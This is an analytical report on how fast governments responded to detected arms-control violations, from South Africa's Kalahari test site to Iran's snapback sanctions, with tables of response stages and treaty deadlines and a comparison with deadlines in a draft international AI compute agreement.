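South African workers finished one shaft for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert in 1976 and a second in 1977. A Soviet satellite found the site on July 30, 1977, and another passed over it on August 6 (Barletta and Ellington, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, 1999). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging (National Security Archive, *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977*, 2023).

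The warning seems to have surprised Washington. On August 8 Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter there was no evidence of a test site, although a December 1976 report had described South African experiments that could be related to weapons. Two days later, in the draft reply *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, Christopher (1977) asked Moscow for the site's coordinates. The History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* suggests the Americans already had similar satellite images. If they did, analysts had probably not recognized the shafts, since Christopher had no obvious reason to mislead the president in a secret memorandum.

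By August 13 the State Department thought it probable that South Africa had built a test site. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Philip Farley (1977) did not expect conclusive evidence soon, but he recommended acting at once because a delay might allow a test and a conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on August 22. He proposed demanding an inspection, giving South Africa only a few days to answer, and threatening to end all nuclear cooperation if it refused. His plan would also let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting its purpose, provided that it renounced testing, put all its nuclear plants under safeguards and joined the NPT.

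South Africa conceded much less. *South African Nuclear Issue* (MacFarlane, 1977), a State Department cable of August 22, lists three assurances that Washington had requested and notes that it had received only partial ones. The next day, Carter announced that South Africa had given all three (*The President's News Conference*, 1977). South Africa said that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never conduct a nuclear test. It then covered the shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site. No inspectors came, and South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991.

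The assurance about weapons was false. Within about a week Owen Horwood, the finance minister, said that if South Africa wanted to do other things with its nuclear potential, "we will jolly well do so" (The Press of New Zealand, 1977). In October Prime Minister John Vorster again denied that the country had a nuclear program, in *Letter from South African Prime Minister Vorster to US President Carter* (1977). South Africa completed its first deliverable weapon in 1982 and had six by the end of the decade. It gave them up only after a new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided in 1989 to end the country's isolation.

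In *Information Items*, Brzezinski (1977), Carter's national security adviser, passed on American intelligence analysts' view that no foreseeable circumstances would end the program, and that no credible Western threat would prevent a test once South Africa had decided on one. They were right about the program, but they had assumed that South Africa could test within weeks, when it had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. According to Barletta and Ellington, South Africa planned a "cold" test with a depleted uranium core for August 1977 and a real test for 1978. Carter's quick response therefore stopped preparations that were less urgent than he believed, and it was not effective against the weapons program itself.

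### Taiwan's plutonium plant, 1988

Taiwan started working toward nuclear weapons in the 1960s, after China tested its first bomb. It wanted the ability to build weapons at short notice rather than a stockpile. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American suspicions grew in 1973, when Taiwanese officials approached French and Belgian companies about a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The officials promised an American delegation that they would stop, but in 1976 the United States learned of new talks with European firms.

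The United States secretly confronted Taiwan that year and in each of the next two, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In April 1977 Taiwan accepted almost all of a list of American demands. The State Department has documented that within weeks Brzezinski told Carter the island's nuclear research institute had orders to end a reactor project and close a laboratory. This was also a quick success, but it didn't last. The 1977 agreement left room for interpretation, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. In 1985 a powerful general, Hau Pei-tsun, ordered the institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months, and Taiwan began building a secret plutonium plant.

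Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, became a CIA informant in 1984 and met a CIA officer every few months, Eric Cheung reported for CNN in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In January 1988 the CIA moved Chang and his family to the United States. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the program.

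Taiwan gave in quickly. The laboratory closed several days after Chang's arrival, according to the Taipei Times (2017). By March 24 Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor that would have supplied it, according to press reports summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Fifty trucks filled the plant with concrete. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* shows State Department papers from June about shipping Taiwan's heavy water, which the reactor needed, to the United States. The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports that Washington had no significant concerns left by late 1988, though removing most of the used fuel took a few years.

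The United States had enormous leverage because Taiwan relied on it for defense and for the enriched uranium in its power reactors. But Taiwan had been just as dependent in the 1970s, when it resumed its secret work after each promise to stop. Chang's evidence made a difference because Taiwan had always had a convincing civilian explanation for its work. David Albright, who coauthored the institute's book on the program, told CNN that Chang gave the United States evidence "that Taiwan couldn't deny".

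The evidence doesn't explain why the United States waited until 1988, four years after Chang began to inform. Using his information earlier could have exposed him. According to the institute, politics also affected the timing, because the administration feared that General Hau would seize power when Chiang died and order the production of weapons. The United States therefore ended years of waiting when it seemed likely to lose its chance to respond.

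### Libya, 2003

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that a German freighter, the BBC China, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya (HeraldNet, *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*, 2003). The ship's owner agreed to divert it, and an American warship escorted it to port in early October (Deutsche Welle, *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*). On December 19, Libya renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to keep only missiles with ranges up to 300 kilometers (Hart and Kile, *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, a SIPRI chapter).

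Libya renounced its weapons 12 weeks after the discovery, but the head of Libyan intelligence had already approached British intelligence with an offer to do so in March 2003, according to the same SIPRI chapter. Being caught may therefore not fully explain the decision. Libya was already trying to end its isolation. In August it accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and in September the Security Council lifted its sanctions, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya’s Iraq War Timeline*.

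Officials disagreed about how much the seizure contributed. The Arms Control Association quotes a State Department spokesperson who thought it might have influenced Libya's decision to cooperate, and reports that a senior intelligence official denied that it was the trigger, because the talks were already under way. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, stressed diplomacy. The invasion of Iraq had also begun in the month Libya made its first approach, and John Bolton said soon afterwards that Iraq's fate should be a warning. The seizure cannot have started the talks, but it may well have led them to conclude sooner, since Libya could no longer bargain while hiding its enrichment program. American and British experts made the first of their two visits that October.

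Intelligence agencies had known about the program for much longer. The Butler review, an official British inquiry of 2004, found that by April 2000 British intelligence suspected a supply of enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Counted from then, the response took about three years and eight months. Probably no one had a plan in case Libya refused, either. In an article carried by Zawya (2004), a Western security official said of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, "But if he hadn't, what could we have done?" The program Libya gave up had not produced a finished weapon, and the inspectors found much of the equipment still in shipping crates.

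Inspectors dismantled the nuclear program and the chemical weapons that Libya declared. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported chemical munitions that he had not declared.

### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government put the toll at more than 1,400 and blamed President Assad's forces. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing such weapons, but it was a party to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using them in war.

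President Obama had said a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line". He now prepared to bomb Syria, but the British parliament voted against taking part and Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. On September 9 a reporter asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not. Russia took up the idea within hours. By September 14 the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan and Syria had applied to join the Convention. On September 27, 37 days after the chemical attack, the Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118.

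Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on June 23, 2014. Other states destroyed most of the stock abroad, including the most dangerous chemicals, which an American crew neutralized on a ship at sea. Removing the chemicals during a civil war was a large achievement, but it took ten months from the attack. American agencies had already said in April 2013, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. In June they expressed high confidence, and the administration responded by promising the rebels military support.

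The response was also incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation found the government responsible. In Resolution 2118, the Security Council had threatened measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them required another vote, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In 2025, after Assad's fall, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected with chemical weapons, far more than his government had declared.

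Removing the declared chemical weapons took away much of Syria's advantage, since Assad lost most of a stockpile that could have killed many more people. But the response was effective only for the declared part of the program.

### The Security Council and North Korea's nuclear tests

Seismic stations around the world record a nuclear test within minutes, and North Korea announced each of its tests. The Security Council therefore spent almost all of its response time bargaining rather than confirming that a test had happened.

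| Test | Resolution | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 1718, October 14, 2006 | 5 |
| May 25, 2009 | 1874, June 12, 2009 | 18 |
| February 12, 2013 | 2094, March 7, 2013 | 23 |
| January 6, 2016 | 2270, March 2, 2016 | 56 |
| September 9, 2016 | 2321, November 30, 2016 | 82 |
| September 3, 2017 | 2375, September 11, 2017 | 8 |

The two slowest resolutions were also among the most ambitious. They limited North Korea's sales of coal and other minerals, which went mostly to China. The United States and China had to settle the details before the rest of the Council could vote. After the sixth test, the United States got a vote in eight days, partly by giving up its demand for a complete ban on oil sales to North Korea.

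The UN Security Council, which has 15 members and five vetoes, can thus agree on sanctions in a median time of about three weeks when the facts are plain. But none of these fast responses was effective. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the first resolution. It has not tested since September 2017, and sanctions may have encouraged Kim Jong Un to negotiate with President Trump in 2018. However, Kim said he was stopping because his weapons no longer needed testing, and North Korea has continued to make material for more weapons.

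### Counting from earlier knowledge

| Case | Time from the usual starting point to the first major result | Time from an earlier warning | What the response left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 13 days | 11 weeks (McCone's suspicion) | Short-range nuclear warheads, withdrawn by December 1962 |
| South Africa | 17 days | 8 months (report of possible weapons work) | The weapons program |
| Taiwan | Under 3 months | About 4 years (Chang becomes an informant) | Nothing known |
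| Libya | 12 weeks | 3 years 8 months (British intelligence) | Some chemical munitions |
| Syria | 37 days | 5 months (first American assessment of sarin use) | Undeclared chemicals and repeated attacks |

Some of the earlier dates are fairer starting points than others. McCone based his suspicion on Soviet motives and had no photographs, so it was not a detection. Chang, however, was giving the CIA direct evidence about the institute's work years before 1988, so Taiwan's case counts as fast only if the response is measured from when Washington decided to act.

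### What made the responses fast

The fast cases share several conditions, but some slow cases had them too. A condition explains speed best if nearly all fast cases had it and few slow cases did.

| Condition | Fast cases that lacked it | Slow cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable evidence | South Africa | Krasnoyarsk, North Korea's tests |
| One government deciding on the response | Libya and Syria, with two each | Krasnoyarsk, 9M729 |
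| A visible deadline | Libya | Krasnoyarsk, 9M729 |
| A credible threat | None | 9M729 |
| Leverage over something the violator valued more than the weapon | South Africa, in part | Krasnoyarsk, from the late 1980s |
| An acceptable way out | None | Iran from 2003 to 2005 |

Good evidence shortens the recognition stage and makes denial harder, but does little to speed up the later stages. Carter's officials got an answer in ten days while acting only on a probability, whereas Reagan's officials had photographs of a radar on an illegal site and waited almost seven years for its demolition to begin.

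The number of governments involved explains less about the speed of a response than Koch and colleagues' comparison of treaties might suggest. The United States could decide alone how to respond to the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile, yet both cases took years. In Syria, having a second government involved helped, because Russia could press the Assad government, an ally that would not have trusted an American promise.

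Deadlines affected the responding governments more than the violators. The State Department moved faster because the Lagos conference was approaching, and Israel did so because the Al Kibar reactor would soon start up. But the expected completion of the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987 did not prompt a decision in Washington, where few officials thought an operating radar would do much harm. In the 9M729 case, the United States gave Russia a 60-day ultimatum, and Russia let it expire.

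That ultimatum was credible, since the United States did leave the INF Treaty, but Russia may have been glad that the treaty ended. A threat works only if the violator fears the consequence more than it wants the weapon. Taiwan could not do without American protection. Assad needed his air force more than his sarin, and Libya wanted trade more than centrifuge parts. North Korea's leaders appear to regard nuclear weapons as the guarantee of their survival, so no sanction has persuaded them to give the weapons up. A violator's priorities can also change with time. Gorbachev, for example, came to want the arms treaty that Washington was withholding over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

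A way to stop without total humiliation seems to matter almost as much, and the violator had one in each of the five cases. Khrushchev had the American promise not to invade Cuba, South Africa never had to admit what the shafts were for, and American officials handled Taiwan in private. By contrast, the United States refused every trade over Krasnoyarsk. But a violator can use an offered way out to gain time, as Iran did when it temporarily suspended enrichment. The offer probably works best together with a threat that is both close and serious, as in Cuba and Syria.

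These two conditions, a loss that the violator fears and a way to back down that it can accept, fit the cases better than the others do. The fit is partly circular, because outsiders usually infer what a government valued from what it gave up. The conditions are also easier to recognize afterwards. On August 22, 1977, for example, American analysts saw no Western threat that could deter a South African test, and South Africa's assurances arrived the next day.

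Several of the fast responses were also less thorough, because governments settled for what they could get and check quickly. Carter accepted a promise without an inspection, and Kennedy counted missiles on ships without searching Cuba. The plan for Syria began with Assad's own list of his weapons. Taiwan's program closed quickly and, as far as anyone knows, completely, but by 1988 American officials had been visiting its nuclear laboratories for more than a decade.

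## Time limits written into treaties, and whether they were kept

In 1977 the State Department chose a deadline for South Africa during the crisis. Some agreements set deadlines in advance, so their texts show how quickly negotiators who didn't yet know which state would be accused thought states should act.

| Agreement and clause | Required step | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX(2) | Answer a question about compliance | 10 days | Members have used it |
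| Chemical Weapons Convention, Verification Annex, Part X(39) | Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 108 hours after they arrive in the country | Never used |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Article IV | Decide on an inspection, then get inspectors to the country | 4 days to decide, 6 days to arrive | Treaty not in force |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Annex I, section Q | Settle a dispute over access | 24 days | Never used |
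| Security Council Resolution 2231, paragraphs 11 and 12 | Vote to continue sanctions relief, or sanctions return | 30 days | Kept in September 2025 |
| INF Treaty, Article XV | Give notice before leaving | 6 months | Kept by the United States in 2019 |
| NPT, Article X | Give notice before leaving | 3 months | North Korea claimed to need only one day |

Most of these limits concern establishing the facts or leaving the agreement. Only the Security Council's 30 days ends in a penalty.

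### Inspections within hours or days

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory without first asking for an explanation. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

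The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets time limits for inspecting a state accused of a violation. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 36 hours it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours over where the perimeter should run. The inspection itself can last 84 hours. Apart from travel, the process should take about eight and a half days from the accusation to the inspectors' departure.

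No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused several countries of breaking the convention. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the violator. That fits Syria, which Russia protected. But the convention's rules also give accusers reasons to hold back. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. After the inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

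Members have preferred gentler methods. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of shortcomings through informal clarifications, technical assistance and Council decisions that set specific targets. But in October 2021, 45 members used the rule requiring answers within 10 days to question Russia about the nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, but with questions of its own.

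The convention's deadlines also cover only fact-finding. The Council must review an inspection report as soon as it arrives, but has no deadline for deciding on a penalty or enforcing it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives its Executive Council 96 hours to decide on an inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favor, so an accuser has to win support instead of merely avoiding a large majority against it. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. The negotiators had reason to set short deadlines, because aftershocks die away and some of the radioactive gases from an explosion decay within weeks. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not, so these deadlines did not apply after any of North Korea's six tests.

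### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

The 2015 deal allowed the IAEA to ask for access to undeclared sites in Iran that it found suspicious. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Supporters answered that uranium leaves traces for much longer. Inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar nine months after the bombing, which supports this answer.

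The time limit also depended on votes. Five of the eight participants could overrule Iran, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had exactly five votes. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four could no longer outvote Iran without Russia or China.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran to let inspectors visit two places, and Iran refused. Nobody took the dispute to the Joint Commission. The IAEA's Board later passed a resolution, and Iran then agreed to admit the inspectors in late August, about seven months after the request.

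### How snapback reversed the veto

The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and the negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted a way to restore them that Russia or China could not veto. They wrote a procedure known as "snapback" into the deal, and the Council made it binding in Resolution 2231:

1. A participant that believes another has broken the deal complains to the Joint Commission. The commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days to settle the matter, unless the participants agree to take longer.
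2. If they fail, the participant can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days end.

The vote is on keeping the sanctions relief, so a veto restores the sanctions instead of blocking them. Inaction also restores them. The procedure doesn't require a collective finding, only that one participant believes a serious breach has occurred. The process should take at most 65 days from complaint to sanctions.

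In practice the first step had no firm time limit. Britain, France and Germany started it in January 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits, but the participants extended the talks and never finished them. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to start the 30-day period itself. Most Council members answered that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal, and they did not treat the sanctions as restored.

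### The use of snapback in 2025

Resolution 2231 and the right to use snapback were both due to expire on October 18, 2025. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on August 28. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On September 9 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but the three governments did not think this was enough.

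On September 19 only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, which needed nine votes, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule on September 27.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three governments had not completed the dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves, partly by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The first objection had some substance, because the deal calls for a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust that procedure. But for sanctions to return, Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant notify the Council and that the Council fail to vote for relief, and both happened. Iran also says the resolution and all its provisions have since expired. Its deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein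 Darzi, repeated this after a Council meeting in December 2026, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). That argument is weak if the sanctions had already returned three weeks before the expiry date.

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalize work on its ballistic missiles, but enforcement has been poor. China and Russia deny that the committee overseeing the sanctions is legitimate, which has effectively blocked its work (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Snapback also authorized a panel of experts to report on evasion, but the Council never approved its members. On September 17, 2026, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia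 and China vetoed the proposal (Gulf News, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). Under the snapback procedure, no member could veto the return of sanctions, but permanent members could still veto later decisions needed to enforce them.

The United States has looked for a way to bypass the Council, and *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) describes its campaign for another monitoring body. France has suggested copying the team that several governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

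Snapback reimposed sanctions on schedule, but they have not restored compliance so far. Inspectors still cannot verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, last measured at 440.9 kilograms, and Iran later abandoned the Cairo arrangement. Any economic effect is hard to isolate, because American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world's trade and a war began five months after snapback.

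### Notice before leaving

*Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) gives 12 months as the default notice period in treaty law when a treaty allows withdrawal but sets no period of its own. Arms control treaties often set shorter ones. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START I required six months, while New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three. Many of these treaties also require the departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Negotiators evidently wanted governments to be able to leave fairly quickly if their security was at stake.

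The United States observed the INF Treaty's six-month notice period for withdrawal in 2019. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the required three months ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the earlier notice period remained. Many governments still do not recognize that withdrawal. A notice period may therefore delay a law-abiding state's response to a violation more than it delays the violator's departure.

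### Scoring how automatic an agreement is

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. They combined six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of access that inspectors get
- whether inspections start automatically or can be delayed or refused
- how many phases of a weapon's life the provisions cover
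- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions on national technical means

The first two variables have a weight of 2 each, automatic triggers and phase coverage 1.5 each, and the others less. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the Iran deal at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does.

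They conclude that oversight works best when it prioritizes deep access and automatic triggers. The scores cannot establish this, because they measure the written terms of agreements and depend on weights the researchers chose. Three of the four highest-scoring agreements later broke down over compliance or withdrawal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022. The treaty's commission could decide only by consensus, and it had not met since October 2021. The United States formally reported noncompliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. New START's strong inspection rights did not help once Russia refused to honor them.

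### Deadlines in a draft AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows its inspection and dispute procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortens several of the deadlines.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the accused state | 10 days | 5 days |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Automatic unless three quarters of the Council object within 12 hours | Consensus of the Council, with no deadline |
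| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Decision on a penalty | No deadline | No deadline |
| Notice before leaving | 90 days | 12 months |

According to the commentary on the draft, even five days may be too slow. The approval rule is a more serious weakness. The draft requires consensus in a council that starts with only the United States and China, and, unlike the convention, it lets the accused state vote. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centers before the 24 hours began.

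The draft lets officials search people as well as vehicles leaving a suspected site, whereas the chemical convention exempts people and their personal cars. The stricter rule is useful because someone could carry a stored AI model out by hand. But a day's warning may still be enough to stop a computation and delete the records, which would leave no evidence as durable as uranium dust.

Two other clauses could produce a much faster response. Article VII requires a declared site to switch off its chips if the agreement's technical body judges that it cannot verify what the chips are doing. Like snapback, this rule makes the penalty the default, so inspectors do not need to prove a violation first. The rule would not help with chips that a state has hidden.

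Article XII allows more drastic action against hidden chips. Any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and in an emergency it need not try sanctions first. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. This would give legal cover to a strike like Israel's on Al Kibar, but it would also let one government act on a mistake like the one about Iraq's weapons. It is also doubtful that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate.

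Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a less dangerous automatic trigger. Unusual patterns in electricity use, chip exports or cloud computing would start an inspection without any government having to accuse another. They acknowledge that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would still have to judge what they found.

Proposals also differ on how much notice a state should give before leaving. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Members could then leave in time to compete with an outsider that had started building. Four months would be short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, because the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip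 clusters during that time. A state leaving to train a forbidden model would have little reason to comply.

### Which stages a deadline can shorten

Written deadlines work best at the confrontation stage. A state that must answer within ten days can usually do so, though nothing compels it to answer well. Deadlines for access could also speed up a formal finding, but no government has used the strictest ones, so this is untested.

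A deadline can shorten the decision stage if the agreement specifies what happens when nobody decides in time. The best evidence is snapback, which restored sanctions on Iran in 30 days over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. By contrast, the IAEA Board took almost 15 months after its 2025 finding to refer Iran to the Council.

But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for about six years before anyone succeeded in starting those 30 days. The three European governments probably acted when they did because their right to do so was about to expire. Setting a date when the power to respond expires may therefore make states act sooner than a time limit on the procedure does, though they can no longer use that power after the date passes.

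A treaty clause cannot make analysts recognize a violation sooner, although automatic triggers might bring inspectors in while the analysts are still unsure. A deadline also cannot make a penalty work. None of these agreements limits the effect stage, and a state that can bear the penalty can prolong that stage indefinitely. A penalty that physically stops the violation, such as switching off the chips, would be an exception, but inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

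## The cases compared, with unresolved cases and bias

In most of the cases, the longest delay came during recognition or effect, the two stages that written deadlines do least to shorten.

The table divides twelve cases into the five stages, with the longest stage in bold. A plus sign marks an unresolved case, tracked until early December 2026 or until the relevant treaty or government ended. "In all" means that a figure includes the earlier stages marked with a dash, which have no separate dates.

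| Case and year of detection | Recognition | Confrontation | Formal finding | Decision | Effect | Total from first sign | Total from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | Under 1 month | Under 1 month | 19 months | None | **5 years 3 months** | 6 years 10 months | 6 years 10 months |
| 9M729 missile, 2011 | **3 to 4 years** | 17 months | 14 months | **3 years 5 months** | 20 months+ | About 11 years+ | 7 years 7 months+ |
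| North Korea's plutonium, 1992 | – | – | 10 months in all | 18 months | **32 years+** | 34 years+ | 34 years+ |
| North Korea's enrichment, 2002 | 3 years | 2 months | Under 2 weeks | 1 month | **24 years+** | 27 years+ | 24 years 4 months+ |
| Iran's enrichment, 2002 | Not known | – | 3 years 1 month in all | 15 months | **9 years 1 month** | Not known | 13 years 5 months |
| Iran's undeclared sites, 2019 | – | Up to 1 year in all | **5 years 5 months** | 15 months | 3 months+ | About 7 years+ | About 7 years+ |
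| Al Kibar reactor, 2007 | **8 to 10 years** | Skipped | Skipped | 6 months | Same day | 8 to 10 years | 6 months |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Not known | – | 2 months in all | 3 months | **11 years+** | Not known | 11 years 8 months+ |
| Taiwan's plutonium plant, 1984 | Not known | **About 4 years** | Skipped | – | 3 months in all | Not known | About 4 years |
| Libya's centrifuges, 2003 | **3 years 5 months** | – | Skipped | – | 12 weeks in all | 3 years 8 months | 12 weeks |
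| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | 1 day | Skipped | Skipped | **7 days** | 6 days | 14 days | 13 days |
| South Africa's test site, 1977 | **8 months** | – | Skipped | – | 10 days in all | 8 months | 10 days |

Some boundaries between stages are matters of judgment. The Krasnoyarsk row is based on the assumption that Washington had chosen its countermeasure, withholding a new arms treaty, by the time it made its firm finding in February 1985. But shortly before the 1988 election, an official told the Los Angeles Times that a Pentagon study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" would not be complete until November 1. If the decision stage lasted until then, it took 3 years and 9 months, and the effect stage took only 18 months.

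The effect stage was the longest in five of the twelve cases. This is partly an artifact, because effect is the last stage and an unresolved case stays in it indefinitely. Only two of the five, Krasnoyarsk and Iran's enrichment, left it.

### Why an average misleads

The calculations below exclude the Cuban and South African cases, which were not violations. Of the remaining ten, five ended in an effective response, after 12 weeks, 6 months, 4 years, 6 years 10 months, and 13 years 5 months. These times average 5 years, but that figure leaves out the five cases in which no response worked.

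Adding those five cases at their present length raises the average to 11 years. But this treats North Korea as if it had given up its weapons in December 2026. Three of the five cases are still open, and the average grows by almost four months for every year they all stay open.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some of their patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their solution, survival analysis, is to work out what share of cases remained open after a given time. For the ten violations, the steps are:

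1. Start every case at its date of detection.
2. At six months, one year, three years and six years, count the cases that had met an effective response.
3. Divide the number still unresolved by the number of cases observed for at least that long. This is ten throughout, because even the shortest unresolved case, Iran's undeclared sites, has lasted about seven years.

| Time since detection | Newly resolved | Calculation | Share unresolved |
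|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Libya, Al Kibar | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| 1 year | None | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| 3 years | None | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| 6 years | Taiwan | 7 ÷ 10 | 70% |

After six years, some cases drop out of the record unresolved, as the 9M729 case did when the INF Treaty ended, and the calculation has to allow for this. Seven cases were open just before the Soviet Union began dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, so resolving that case lowered the estimated share of cases still unresolved by a seventh, from 70 to 60 percent. Only three cases had been observed, still open, for the 13 years and 5 months it took for the limits on Iran to take effect. Resolving one of the three lowered the estimate by a third, to 40 percent, but that last figure means little with so few cases left.

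The results depend on several choices. North Korea's plutonium counts as unresolved because the 1994 freeze left the country with whatever it had already hidden. Syria's chemical weapons count as unresolved because the attacks continued. Libya's lag ends with its promise to disarm because the dismantling has no single date. Taiwan's lag begins when the CIA's informant started work. If the CIA reached its judgment a year or more later, the three-year share could be 70 percent.

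The calculation leaves out Iraq, whose nuclear program inspectors dismantled gradually between 1991 and 1997. Counting Iraq as resolved within six years would lower the six-year share to 64 percent. The calculation also leaves out Romania, South Korea and Egypt, where the main violations had ended before anyone detected them.

### A looser definition of success

A looser definition of an effective response would also accept a partial or temporary halt.

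| Time since detection | Newly resolved | Calculation | Share unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Libya, Al Kibar | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| 1 year | None | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| 3 years | Iran (2003 suspension), Syria (removal of declared chemicals), North Korea (1994 plutonium freeze) | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| 6 years | Taiwan, Krasnoyarsk (halt in construction) | 3 ÷ 10 | 30% |

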